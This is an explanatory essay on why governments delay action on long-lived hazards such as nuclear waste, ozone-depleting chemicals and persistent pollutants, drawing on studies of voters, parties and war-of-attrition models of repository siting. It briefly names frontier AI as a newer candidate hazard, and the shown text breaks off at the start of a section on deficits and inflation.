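# Why societies defer decisions on long-horizon technological hazards, and what ends the delay

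## Long-lived technological hazards and what counts as deferring them

A long-horizon hazard is one where most of the harm from a technology occurs a decade or more after the decisions that cause or prevent it. A nuclear reactor, for example, produces electricity for some decades and leaves behind fuel that stays dangerous for longer than any state has lasted. Other examples are gases that thin the ozone layer and toxic chemicals that build up in the body over a lifetime. The people who benefit from such a technology are mostly not the people it would harm, many of whom have not been born yet.

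Governments sometimes accept a loss now for a larger benefit later, which the political scientist Alan Jacobs calls a policy investment in *The Politics of When* (2008). He developed the idea by studying pensions. In 1977 the US Congress raised payroll taxes, at an initial cost of more than 0.4 per cent of GDP a year, so that benefits could stay level until 2029 without another tax rise. Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain faced a similar shortfall in 1986 and responded mostly by cutting the pensions of people who would retire many years later. Both reforms eased the long-run deficit, but the British one did so by moving a future loss from taxpayers to pensioners, which Jacobs calls delayed redistribution. A country that exports its toxic waste does something similar, since it removes its own problem without reducing the hazard.

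Jacobs adds that a precaution is a good investment only if its return exceeds the investor's discount rate, the yearly percentage by which people mark down later benefits, and beats other uses of the money. The choice of rate makes a large difference over long periods. A benefit worth $1 million in a hundred years justifies spending about $52,000 today at a rate of 3 per cent, and about $370,000 at 1 per cent. Two officials who agree on every fact about a hazard can therefore disagree about whether to act because they use different rates.

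Deferral means not making a decision, or not carrying it out, after the hazard is recognised and a workable response exists. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* uses simulations to show that human-made chemicals were already thinning the upper ozone layer between 1950 and 1964, with a trend about eleven times the size of natural variation. Nobody knew this at the time, so inaction in those years was not deferral. Whether a workable response exists usually depends on whether there is a substitute, another product or process that does the same job without the hazard. Makers of spray cans had other propellants available in the mid-1970s, but makers of refrigerators had no ready replacement, so deferral began later for them. Governments that would rather wait tend to dispute that one of the two conditions has been met, sometimes with good reason.

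Deferral is sometimes justified. Spent nuclear fuel gives off less heat each year, so fuel that has cooled for forty years is easier to bury than fuel fresh from the reactor.

Delay comes in three kinds:

- **No decision.** Scientists warned about ozone-depleting gases in 1974, and no treaty limited their production until 1987.
- **A decision not carried out.** A US law of 1982 set 1998 as the year in which the federal government would start taking spent fuel from power companies. It has still not started.
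- **A decision reversed.** Congress approved Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the American disposal site in 2002, and in 2010 a new administration moved to withdraw the licence application.

When a government reverses a decision, the hazard is again without a working decision, so the reversal counts as deferral from then on. Reversal is also the clearest symptom of what economists call a commitment problem, in which today's decision-makers cannot bind those who will hold power later. The three kinds of deferral (never deciding, not carrying out a decision, and reversing one) need separate explanations. A government may never decide because no voter is asking it to, and may fail to carry out a decision because a host region refuses. A list of laws and their dates would miss decisions that were never carried out or were later reversed.

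### Spent fuel, CFCs and persistent pollutants

Nuclear fuel consists of uranium oxide pellets in long metal rods. In a reactor, uranium atoms split and give off heat, and after a few years the rods no longer sustain the reaction well enough to keep using. Most of the spent fuel is still uranium, but the danger comes from the remaining few per cent, which includes caesium-137, whose radioactivity halves every 30 years, and plutonium-239, which takes about 24,000 years to halve. After 300 years, or ten half-lives, only a thousandth of the caesium remains, but 99 per cent of the plutonium does. Freshly discharged fuel would give an unshielded person a fatal dose within minutes. Operators keep it under water for several years, and afterwards often in heavy casks. Pools and casks work well, but they need guards and upkeep, which nobody can promise for tens of thousands of years. The usual solution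 is a geological repository, a set of tunnels hundreds of metres underground for the permanent disposal of radioactive waste. It is designed mainly to keep groundwater from dissolving the fuel and carrying it back to the surface. In the Finnish design, the operator seals the fuel in iron-and-copper canisters and places them in bedrock 400 to 450 metres down, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026).

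Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, date from the 1920s, when chemists wanted a refrigerant that would neither burn nor poison anyone. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a policy brief from a sustainable-development institute, lists their later uses: spray cans, air conditioning, foams and the cleaning of electronics. The same stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen makes them harmful higher up. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, ten to fifty kilometres above the ground, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each atom then goes through a cycle:

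Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy more than 100,000 molecules of ozone. Ozone absorbs most of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. The loss is far worse over Antarctica, where a ring of winds traps very cold air. Clouds form in this air, and reactions involving the cloud particles speed up the destruction, according to NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), the regular review by an international panel of scientists, puts the atmospheric lifetime of CFC-12 at more than 100 years. At that rate, over 60 per cent of what a factory released fifty years ago is still in the air.

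A persistent pollutant is a toxic chemical that breaks down very slowly, builds up in living things and travels far. It persists because it has strong chemical bonds, above all between carbon and chlorine or carbon and fluorine, that sunlight, water and bacteria do not easily break. Under the Stockholm Convention, the main treaty on these chemicals, a chemical counts as persistent if its half-life is more than two months in water, or more than six months in soil or sediment. Many of the older compounds, such as the insecticide DDT, build up because they dissolve in fat but hardly at all in water, so an animal takes them in faster than it can get rid of them. Their concentration therefore rises from plankton to fish to seals. Many persistent pollutants also evaporate in warm places and condense in cold ones, which carries them to the Arctic, where almost nobody used them.

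Frontier AI is the newest candidate for the list. The term covers the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write, program and carry out long tasks on a computer. Governments and developers worry about risks such as the models helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or humans losing control of them. An AI safety commitment is a law, an official programme or a company's public promise to test, limit, delay or secure frontier AI because of its risks. Frontier AI only partly fits the definition of a long-horizon hazard, because some of the feared harms could come within a few years.

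### Dates and differences

| Hazard | First serious warning | First binding action | Present state, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent nuclear fuel | 1957: a US National Academy of Sciences committee recommends disposal in salt deposits | 1976–77: West German and Swedish laws on final disposal | Mostly in interim storage; one repository has a licence but is not yet open |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974: Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland on CFCs | 1978: US ban on most CFC spray cans; 1987: Montreal Protocol | 99.5 per cent phased out; ozone layer recovering slowly |
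| Persistent pollutants | 1962: Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, on DDT and other pesticides | Around 1970: first national bans on DDT; 2001: Stockholm Convention | Bans or tight limits on the older pesticides; PFAS, a large family of fluorine compounds, still in wide use |

Some of these dates are debatable. The 1957 committee was giving advice on a technical problem more than raising an alarm, so a stricter reader might count the delay on nuclear waste from the 1970s. The American ban on CFC spray cans dates from 1978, when the case against CFCs still rested on laboratory chemistry and calculation. IISD incorrectly places the ban after the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985.

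The entry for nuclear waste refers to Finland, whose government licensed a repository in October 2026. The licence was the first of its kind in the world, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). EconoTimes' *Finland Grants First Operating License for Permanent Spent-Fuel Site* (2026) adds that the operator must finish commissioning tests before it can bury anything. The figure of 99.5 per cent comes from the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the ozone treaties. Emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals fell steeply from the late 1980s, but chlorine and bromine in the air began to decline only around 2000. NOAA's 2022 assessment projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026.

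The hazards also differ in who causes the harm, who pays to prevent it and whether anyone can undo it. Spent fuel is easy to trace to those responsible, because there are few reactor operators and every rod has an owner. The operators or their customers normally pay. Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026) reports that in Finland two power companies, Teollisuuden Voima and Fortum, own the waste company and are responsible for its finances. The community that has to live above the tunnels bears a different kind of burden. Most of the damage has not happened yet, and because the fuel is still where its owners put it, a late decision can still prevent most of the harm.

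A few chemical companies made CFCs, but hundreds of millions of people released them by using spray cans and scrapping refrigerators. Prevention required the manufacturers to give up a product line and the owners of equipment to pay for converting it. In this case the damage is reversible, because sunlight constantly makes new ozone and the layer thickens again as chlorine declines, but the recovery doesn't help people who developed skin cancer in the meantime.

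Persistent pollutants are the worst of the three on this count. They have many makers and thousands of uses, and investigators can seldom tell whose product has contaminated a well. Manufacturers and their customers would pay for prevention, but without it the costs often fall on water companies, farmers and taxpayers. Treatment plants can filter drinking water, but nobody can filter an ocean or the soil of a continent. Deferring a decision on spent fuel for ten years therefore means paying for ten more years of storage and guards, while the same delay for a persistent chemical allows ten more years of production that will stay in the environment for generations.

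### Limits of comparing a few cases

Three hazards are a small sample, and they differ in almost every respect, including the science, the number of firms, the price of a substitute and the countries involved. If one got a quick response and another did not, any of those differences might be the reason. Jacobs had the same difficulty with Britain and the United States, so he compared two American reforms passed under different parties, added Canada as a check, and examined each episode to see whether interest groups and politicians had behaved as his theory implied. *Governing for the Long Term* (Jacobs 2011) extended the analysis to four countries. The same approach works for technological hazards, up to a point. Finland and the United States have much the same kind of fuel to bury but have got very different results, so we can learn more about institutions by comparing them than by comparing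 nuclear waste with CFCs.

How the cases were selected is a harder problem. These cases are familiar because people know how they turned out, or think they do. Warnings that proved false left little trace, so early action looks wiser now than it did at the time. Deferral may also look more common than it is, because there is little trace of products that companies quietly withdrew before anyone was hurt.

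Outcomes are also less settled than they appear. The United Nations weather agency ranks the 2025 ozone hole among the least severe in over two decades (WMO 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes its size to unusual weather and still considers the long-term recovery on track, so neither year alone is strong evidence of how well the treaty works.

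Success in controlling a hazard at one stage can hide a failure at the next. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators exempted ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstock, the raw material for other products, because they assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that this use would shrink. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that 3.6 per cent typically escapes. Feedstock use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, according to the same study as reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). If nothing changes, Reimann and colleagues expect the ozone layer over the middle latitudes to recover about seven years late (range six to eleven).

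## Whether voters punish spending on prevention

The most common explanation of deferral is that voters care only about the present. Spending on a distant hazard annoys taxpayers now, and any credit goes to whoever is in office when the harm would have occurred. Most of the evidence on this comes from floods, storms and fires. Governments spend money both before and after these disasters, so researchers can compare how voters respond to prevention and to relief.

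### Disaster spending and election results

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tests whether the president's party does better in a county when federal disaster spending there rises. It covers presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in nearly all 3,141 US counties. For the three years before each election, it totals spending on relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, separately from spending on preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. It compares each county with itself over time and controls for national swings, disaster damage and the party's previous vote, so a county that often floods or always votes Republican does not distort the result.

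Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 a person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no measurable effect. The estimate was slightly negative but well within the margin of error, so it does not show that voters punish such spending. A president who pays for levees does not measurably lose votes, but forgoes the votes that the same money would have bought as relief. Federal budgets fit that incentive, averaging $3.05 billion a year for relief and $195 million for preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

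Healy and Malhotra also estimated that $1 of preparedness prevents about $15 of damage, a figure that later writers often repeat. They got there in three steps:

1. When preparedness spending in a county rose by 1 per cent over two four-year election cycles, damage in the next cycle fell by 0.105 per cent. National damage averaged $47.0 billion a cycle, so a 1 per cent rise everywhere would have saved about $49.4 million.
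2. One per cent of preparedness spending over two cycles was $6.7 million. Dividing the saving by the cost gives $7.37 for each dollar.
3. A levee lasts longer than four years, so the savings recur. Healy and Malhotra assumed that the works lose 6 per cent of their value a year and discounted later savings at 4 per cent a year. Over four years these rates compound to factors of 1.26 and 1.17, and the sum of all future savings is $7.37 ÷ (1.17 × 1.26 − 1), or about $15.

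The result is imprecise, since the statistical margin on the 0.105 alone would allow a total from about $3 to about $27. It is also an average, and governments probably do the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar would save less than the average. Still, even $3 back on each dollar would be a good investment.

The article's own tests count against simple short-sightedness, despite the word "myopic" in its title. Spending in the last year before an election had much the same effect as spending over three years. Voters did not favour preparedness projects more when they were larger or when they started and finished within one presidential term. Voters did respond to who got the money, rewarding relief that went directly to individuals but not relief that went to local governments for jobs such as clearing debris. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data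 can't really show whether voters would reward prevention that reached them personally.

### What Americans say they want

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short argue that researchers have misread these election results as a lack of public support for prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, after the Covid pandemic had faded from the news. They warned respondents that more spending might mean higher taxes and asked whether prevention or relief should come first. In 2021, 69 per cent chose prevention and 20 per cent chose relief. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

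Survey respondents often give the answer that sounds responsible. To try to rule this out, the researchers asked participants to write down whatever came to mind about disaster spending before the survey mentioned prevention. About 30 per cent brought up prevention unprompted, and 33 per cent brought up relief. Counterarguments lowered support for prevention only a little, about as much as they lowered support for relief. The pandemic probably raised support for prevention somewhat. Between the two surveys, support for spending more on prevention fell by 6.6 points, against 3.0 points for relief, though respondents in 2023 still put prevention first.

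The survey also asked each respondent to rate four versions of a governor seeking re-election, who had or had not raised spending on prevention and had or had not raised spending on relief. The governor had paid for any increase by raising taxes and cutting other programmes. Raising prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. The share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief. The survey was more favourable to the governor than a real campaign, where an opponent would attack the tax increase.

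Gilens and colleagues therefore also looked at real votes, and found twelve state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Eleven were referendums that legislatures had put on the general-election ballot. Voters approved nine of these, or 82 per cent, compared with 75 per cent of all such referendums. One more defeat would have put the approval rate for prevention slightly below the average. The comparison is good evidence that voters don't single out prevention for rejection, but it does little to show that they especially like it.

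One of the twelve, California's Proposition 1E of 2006, which raised $4.1 billion for flood control and passed with 64 per cent of the vote, appears in both articles. Gilens and colleagues cite it as evidence that people vote as they tell pollsters they will, because 59.6 per cent of likely voters with an opinion had backed it about two weeks earlier. Healy and Malhotra attribute the support to Hurricane Katrina, which had flooded New Orleans the year before, and expect such support to fade. They cite surveys in which the share of New Orleans residents naming flood defences as a priority fell from 30 per cent in late 2006 to 2 per cent in mid-2008. Some of that drop comes from a change in what was counted, because the first survey included residents' top two priorities and the second only the top one.

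The results of a third survey partly support both sides. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, and the median respondent gave 48 per cent to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino stress that this is less than half. But they also report that federal agencies spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, so preparedness received roughly 3 per cent of the total. The median respondent therefore favoured a much larger share for preparedness than federal agencies had given it.

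Bechtel and Mannino found that people who had lived through a disaster did not want more prevention than others did, whether exposure was measured by respondents' own accounts or by records of damage and injuries in their counties. Information made more difference. Respondents who read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion moved about $5 million more to preparedness. That is a small shift given the size of the claimed savings, so ignorance of the returns can't be the main obstacle. Price also mattered little. Support for a local dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage rose by less than five points on a hundred-point scale when its cost fell from $14 million to $2 million. People seem to like prevention in general, without much regard to how good a particular project is.

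### Why a popular policy can win no votes

The surveys and the election results are consistent if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it. Healy and Malhotra measured how people reacted to spending that most of them probably knew nothing about, while Gilens and colleagues told every respondent what the governor had done. Relief follows an event that is already in the news, but a drainage scheme that works does not attract reporters, so voters don't hear about it and can't reward anyone for it.

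This explanation is plausible, but nobody in this debate has tested it directly. The finding that bigger projects won no more votes counts somewhat against it, since bigger projects should be easier to notice, though Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage. They also report some evidence for it. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters with local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the vote shifted 1.9 per cent more towards the Democrats, who held the presidency, in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the communities may have differed in other ways.

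Politicians' own beliefs probably make the problem worse. Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor surveyed state legislators and the public for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (2022), and found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. Legislators typically believe that their constituents care more about relief, and put it first in the hope of re-election, according to the 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the same research, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. A politician who believes this has little reason to advertise a prevention project, so voters don't hear of it or reward it, which makes the belief look correct.

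Nicholas Short, who co-wrote *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, tells officials in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that a backlash is unlikely under three demanding conditions. The spending must not be wasteful, must have support from both parties and must come with an explanation of the losses it would avoid. The survey described a governor without naming a party, so it provides little evidence about what happens when one party turns a prevention project into a campaign issue.

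Newer studies of real elections mostly support Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters do not reward prevention. *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (Morvan and Paty, 2023) followed French mayors who sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. Mayors lost votes after disasters, and although prevention plans considerably reduced the damage to town budgets, voters did not reward the mayors who had them. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* examines California's temporary bans on insurers dropping homeowners in areas exposed to wildfire. Overall, the bans did not help incumbents. Incumbents gained modestly where few people had lost their insurance before, but not where the problem was chronic, perhaps because voters there thought the help was too little. By contrast, *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy* (Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez) studied a Mexico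 City programme that helped households cope with water shortages, and concluded that such policies can win votes. The programme's benefits went to particular homes, which fits the American finding that voters respond to help they receive themselves.

Voters apparently overlook much of what governments do, whether the benefits come soon or late, so the delay in prevention's benefits doesn't fully explain how voters respond to it. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* examines US counties that gained private investment from the Inflation Reduction Act, a clean-energy subsidy law with quick benefits and few direct costs. Voters in those counties neither consistently rewarded nor consistently punished incumbents in the 2024 elections.

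Voters do punish spending on prevention when they personally face a large cost. *The Electoral Impact of Housing Climate Policy* examines Germany's heating law, which requires many property owners to install cleaner and often more expensive systems. Conservative and far-right opposition parties gained support where the housing stock exposed residents to the highest costs. How a government pays for prevention may therefore matter more to voters than how distant the benefit is.

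### Doubts about delayed benefits

Some voters who care about the future may still oppose paying for it because they don't expect to get what they paid for. Jacobs and Matthews tested this in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), using a proposed reform of Social Security, the US federal pension programme. The reform would have immediately raised taxes and cut pensions by modest amounts to avoid much larger tax rises and cuts later. Some respondents read that without the reform the crisis would come in five years, and others that it would come in forty. Support was nearly 20 per cent higher in the five-year group.

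Jacobs and Matthews (2013), in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, attribute this gap almost entirely to uncertainty. Forecasts can be wrong over forty years, and a later government may spend the money on something else. When they told respondents that the reform was simple bookkeeping and easy to carry out, the gap shrank. Delay mattered only to people who had little trust in government. They found little sign that respondents placed a low value on the future or worried about dying before the benefits came. On this evidence, voters' caution is a fairly reasonable response to the commitment problem.

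If doubt is the obstacle, the design of a policy should affect its popularity. In follow-up studies, Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education or the environment when the money would go into a trust fund legally reserved for that purpose. They were also much more willing to pay fuel taxes for roads and similar projects if their local government, rather than Congress, would oversee the work. *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (Jacobs and Matthews 2017) develops these findings into a general theory that support for a public investment depends on whether institutions make its promised benefits believable.

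### Harms that nobody sees averted

These findings should be applied to long-horizon hazards with caution, because disasters recur within a lifetime. In Healy and Malhotra's data, 95 per cent of the three-year periods before an election brought a county at least one event that did $50,000 or more of damage. People who live by a river can watch it rise and see whether the levee holds. They have no similar way to see whether protection against buried waste or slow pollution is working. Someone who reaches old age without cancer never learns that a ban on some chemical forty years earlier was the reason. If voters fail to reward flood defences, whose benefits they can see every few years, they are even less likely to reward protection that they can never observe.

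Voters may be less reluctant than politicians suppose to support policies whose benefits arrive after their own deaths. Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, asked 2,405 people in Britain to choose from pairs of imaginary life-saving policies that differed in cost, purpose, number of lives saved and delay. Respondents preferred earlier benefits. Those aged 55 and over were 32 percentage points less likely to choose a policy whose benefits would arrive in a hundred years than one whose benefits would arrive within ten. But support did not drop especially sharply once the benefits fell after respondents' expected deaths. The number of lives saved mattered more than the date, and respondents preferred saving many lives late to saving few soon. However, the descriptions gave the expected benefits as plain numbers, which removes much of the doubt that Jacobs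 and Matthews found to be decisive.

These experiments and elections also deal mostly with monetary costs, which are spread across many taxpayers. People may support safe disposal of nuclear waste, and even higher taxes to pay for it, but still vote against a repository under their own town.

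## Why parties and interest groups wait even when action pays

Jacobs (2016) notes in *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies* that democratic governments differ substantially in their willingness to invest in long-term benefits. Short-sighted voters alone would not explain these differences, since they would lead every democracy to defer to much the same extent. Parties and organised interests account for some of the difference. They follow policy far more closely than most voters and may know that early action is cheaper, but each can still do better by waiting.

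### Three hurdles for a policy investment

In *Governing for the Long Term*, Jacobs describes three hurdles that a policy investment has to clear before an elected government adopts it:

1. Electoral risk. Voters have little attention to spare for policy, so a government needs some protection from punishment for the immediate cost.
2. Prediction. The effects of a policy over decades are complex, and politicians have to believe that the benefits will arrive.
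3. Institutional capacity. Interest groups would rather move a future cost onto someone else than pay now to reduce it, so the political system has to make that difficult.

In *Governing for the Future*, Boston (2014) includes a low risk of failure in the second condition. The risk may be low, for instance, because the policy's design gives later politicians few chances to misuse it.

Political security does not guarantee a policy investment, as Margaret Thatcher's pension reform showed. Her government had a huge majority and a divided opposition, and it at first proposed to phase out the state's earnings-related pension and require everyone to pay into an employer's scheme or a personal one. This would have cost the Treasury £1 billion in the first year and saved £26 billion a year by 2033. Employers with their own schemes would have immediately paid another 3 per cent in payroll tax, but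 they would have avoided much of a rise in pension contributions, which they shared with workers, from 2 per cent of earnings in 1991 to 10.6 per cent in 2033.

Employers objected anyway, because if the government cut future pensions instead, their contributions would still fall in the long run and they would pay nothing extra now. Trade unions and welfare groups opposed such cuts but could not stop a cabinet that controlled Parliament. According to Jacobs, pressure from employers decided the argument within the cabinet, and the final version cost only £750 million over five years.

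In the United States in 1977, business groups also wanted gradual benefit cuts. President Carter and the Democratic leaders in the House wanted to use general tax revenue, which would have put more of the cost on companies and the well-off. Each side had enough allies in Congress to block the other, and the pension system was about to run out of money. They settled on higher payroll taxes, which had been nobody's first choice. Much the same happened in 1983 under Ronald Reagan.

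Jacobs concludes that organised groups accept an investment when the people who would otherwise bear the cost can refuse it. That condition is harder to meet for a long-horizon hazard, because people who will live near leaking waste in 2300 lack the organisations and friendly members of Congress that American pensioners had. The American reforms also had a deadline because pension cheques were about to bounce. Jacobs argues that the deadline explains why Congress acted but not why it chose an investment, which seems right. Without a deadline, though, two sides that can block each other may just as easily do nothing.

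### A party that may lose office

Even a party that wants to invest may hesitate if its opponents could be in office when the benefit arrives. Andersson and Lindvall (2018), in *Crises, Investments, and Political Institutions*, build a small model of this in which two parties disagree about what a policy should do but both want it done well. For example, they might disagree about how the government should spend its money, while both want it to have more.

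The distance between the parties' preferred policies is α, which runs from 0 (they agree) to 1 (they want opposite things). In each of two periods, a party's benefit is (1 − d²) × q. Here d is the distance between the policy in force and the one the party wants, and q is the policy's quality, which starts at 1. An investment lowers quality to 1 − ι in the first period and raises it to 1 + y in the second. Whichever party is in office sets its own preferred policy, and the governing party has an even chance of losing the election between the periods. Its reasoning goes as follows:

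1. If it does not invest, it gets 1 now. Later it gets 1 if it wins and 1 − α² if it loses, which averages 1 − α²/2.
2. If it invests, it gets 1 − ι now and an average of (1 + y)(1 − α²/2) later.
3. Investing therefore costs ι now and gains y(1 − α²/2) later. The party invests if the gain is at least as large as the cost, which rearranges to y ≥ 2ι/(2 − α²).

Suppose the investment lowers the policy's quality by a fifth, so ι = 0.2. When the parties agree (α = 0), the party makes any investment that returns at least that much (y ≥ 0.20). At α = 0.5 the investment has to return 0.23, and at α = 1 it has to return 0.40, or twice ι. Moderate disagreement therefore does little harm, but parties that want opposite things will turn down many good investments. A party that is likely to lose the election is even more reluctant to invest. If p is the chance of losing, the condition becomes y ≥ ι/(1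 − pα²), so at α = 1 a party with an 80 per cent chance of defeat needs a return of 1.00, or five times ι.

This is a simple form of the commitment problem. The opposition could promise to use the extra resources in a way that suits the governing party, and both would gain if it kept the promise, but nothing forces it to keep the promise after it has won.

In the model, coalitions make investments that a party governing alone would reject. Suppose two parties want opposite policies, each can veto any change, and current policy lies halfway between their ideals. A party governing alone would reject an investment that costs 0.2 and returns 0.3, because it needs a return of 0.4. In a coalition, the proposing party can combine the investment with a small policy shift toward its own ideal, from 0.50 to about 0.53 on a scale where 0 is its partner's ideal and 1 is its own. The partner accepts because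 its gain from the investment makes up for the shift. Neither party can later change the policy without the other's consent, so both can count on their share of the return. Andersson and Lindvall find that coalitions in the model make every investment that returns more than it costs.

The power to veto changes also makes coalitions slower to act in some crises. A banking crisis may require strict regulation for a while. A party that prefers light regulation might agree to it if it could be sure of removing the rules afterwards, but a coalition partner that likes strict rules could veto their removal. Suppose the parties' ideal levels of regulation are 0.25 and 0.75, and the crisis requires 0.75. If the party that wants 0.25 governs alone, it acts once the crisis threatens to lower quality by 13 per cent. In a coalition, it waits until the threatened loss reaches 20 per cent. Coalitions can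 do better in milder crises where existing policy is already sufficient, because neither party can weaken it on its own.

The model assumes that the parties agree about what the investment will achieve, so neither can doubt that a hazard is real. Dropping that assumption changes the result. In the coalition example, a partner who expected no benefit would demand a policy of about 0.41 in return for its consent, and the other party would then rather not invest. A veto therefore helps when parties distrust each other's future spending but agree on the science, but it lets doubters stop the policy altogether when they don't agree.

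The length of the delay also makes no difference in this model. With even odds at every election, a party is as likely to be in office after one election as after ten, so a benefit forty years away needs no higher return than one five years away. The model explains why opposed parties invest too little, but not why distant benefits get less investment than near ones. It also leaves out laws with an expiry date, which could reassure a reluctant coalition partner in a crisis.

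As evidence, Andersson and Lindvall point out that Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, all with proportional elections, were among the first countries to adopt value-added tax, a costly reform that made later tax collection more efficient. But France, where power is more concentrated, introduced it at about the same time. These cases illustrate the theory, but there are too few of them to test it well.

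### Two regions and one repository

A geological repository may benefit a whole country, but the region that hosts it bears most of the burden. Alesina and Drazen (1989), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, analysed a similar problem in public finance. Countries sometimes let debt and inflation grow for years although everyone agrees that taxes must rise, because each group wants another to pay them. This leads to a war of attrition, in which each group holds out hoping that another will give in first. The groups often settle on terms similar to ones they rejected earlier. Raymond Poincaré stabilised French finances in 1926 with a programme quite similar to his failed one of 1924. By 1926 the right had consolidated its power, and workers bore a disproportionate share of the cost.

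Suppose that either of two regions, North and South, could host a country's only repository. Hosting would cost the host 10 and the other region nothing. Until one of them agrees to host, each pays 1 a year for guarded storage.

For North, another year of waiting costs 1 and saves 10 if South gives in during that year. The cost equals the expected saving when South gives in at a rate of 1/10, or 0.1 a year. South's calculation is the same, so in the balanced outcome both give in at that rate. Their combined rate is 0.2 a year, so the expected delay is 1 ÷ 0.2, or five years. If storage costs each region only 0.1 a year, each gives in at a rate of 0.01, and the expected delay is 50 years. *Wars of Attrition* (Levin, 2004) gives the general rule when both sides know the costs: each side's rate of giving in equals the other's yearly cost of waiting divided by what the other would gain by winning.

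Cheaper storage doesn't save the two regions any money in this example. At either price, each region can expect to spend 5 on storage and has an even chance of paying 10 as host. The expected cost is therefore 10 each, or 20 together, compared with a total of 10 if one region had volunteered at the start. Cheaper storage only spreads the same storage spending over more years. Alesina and Drazen make a similar point about inflation. Where wages and savings rise automatically with prices, people can live with inflation for longer, so the dispute over who should pay to end it can also last longer.

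Compensation has the opposite effect. If the region that escapes hosting pays the host 4, the host is left with a cost of 6 and the other region with a cost of 4. Winning is then worth only 2, and the delay shrinks:

| Extra cost borne by the host | Yearly cost of delay to each region | Rate at which each gives in | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 a year | 5 years |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 a year | 50 years |
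| 2 | 1 | 0.5 a year | 1 year |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 a year | 10 years |

With a payment of 5, both regions would bear the same cost, so neither would have a reason to wait. Alesina and Drazen reach the same result for taxes: agreement is immediate when the burden is divided equally, and the delay grows as the division becomes more unequal. For a repository, this works only if residents accept that money can make up for hosting it. If the payments are spread over decades, the host also has to trust later governments to keep making them, which raises the commitment problem again.

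Levin also describes outcomes in which one side gives in immediately because it is sure that the other never will. A region therefore has an incentive to appear immovable, for example by passing a law against hosting. If both regions pass such laws, neither can give in without repealing its law. Governments negotiating a treaty have a similar reason to hold back and let other countries bear the cost.

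In Alesina and Drazen's model, each side knows how much delay hurts it but can only guess how much it hurts the other. As the other side holds out, each learns that delay hurts its opponent less than it might have. The side that suffers more eventually gives in, and it would have done so at once if both had known from the start that it suffered more. In Gieczewski's *Evolving Wars of Attrition* (2023), the harm from fighting changes over time and both sides can see it. A side surrenders when conditions turn sufficiently against it. It can also gain by giving up part of the prize, if doing so reduces the opponent's incentive to fight more than its own.

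In all of these models, only the losses that the two sides bear themselves hasten a settlement, even though later generations may lose far more from the delay than North or South does. This is probably the main reason to expect wars of attrition to last longer over long-horizon hazards than over inflation, which hurts people at once.

People may be less stubborn than the theory implies. In *Less fighting than expected*, Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008) had pairs of participants compete for a prize while the cost of holding out rose. Each knew their own cost per second but only the range of the other's. They gave in sooner than the model predicts, especially when they could watch the clock run. This was surprising because people had overspent in most experiments on similar contests. But these participants bore the cost of holding out themselves, whereas a governor who refuses a repository may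 become more popular at home while taxpayers elsewhere pay for storage.

### Evidence from deficits and inflation

The largest test of the theory, also from public finance, is *Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi 2006), which used data on rich and developing countries from 1960 to 2003. It counted a country as being in crisis if its budget deficit was in the worst quarter of all observations (at least 4.75 per cent of GDP) or its inflation was at least 14.05 per cent. If the theory is right, a crisis should speed up reform because it makes waiting more painful, and reform should come sooner where opponents have fewer ways to block the government.

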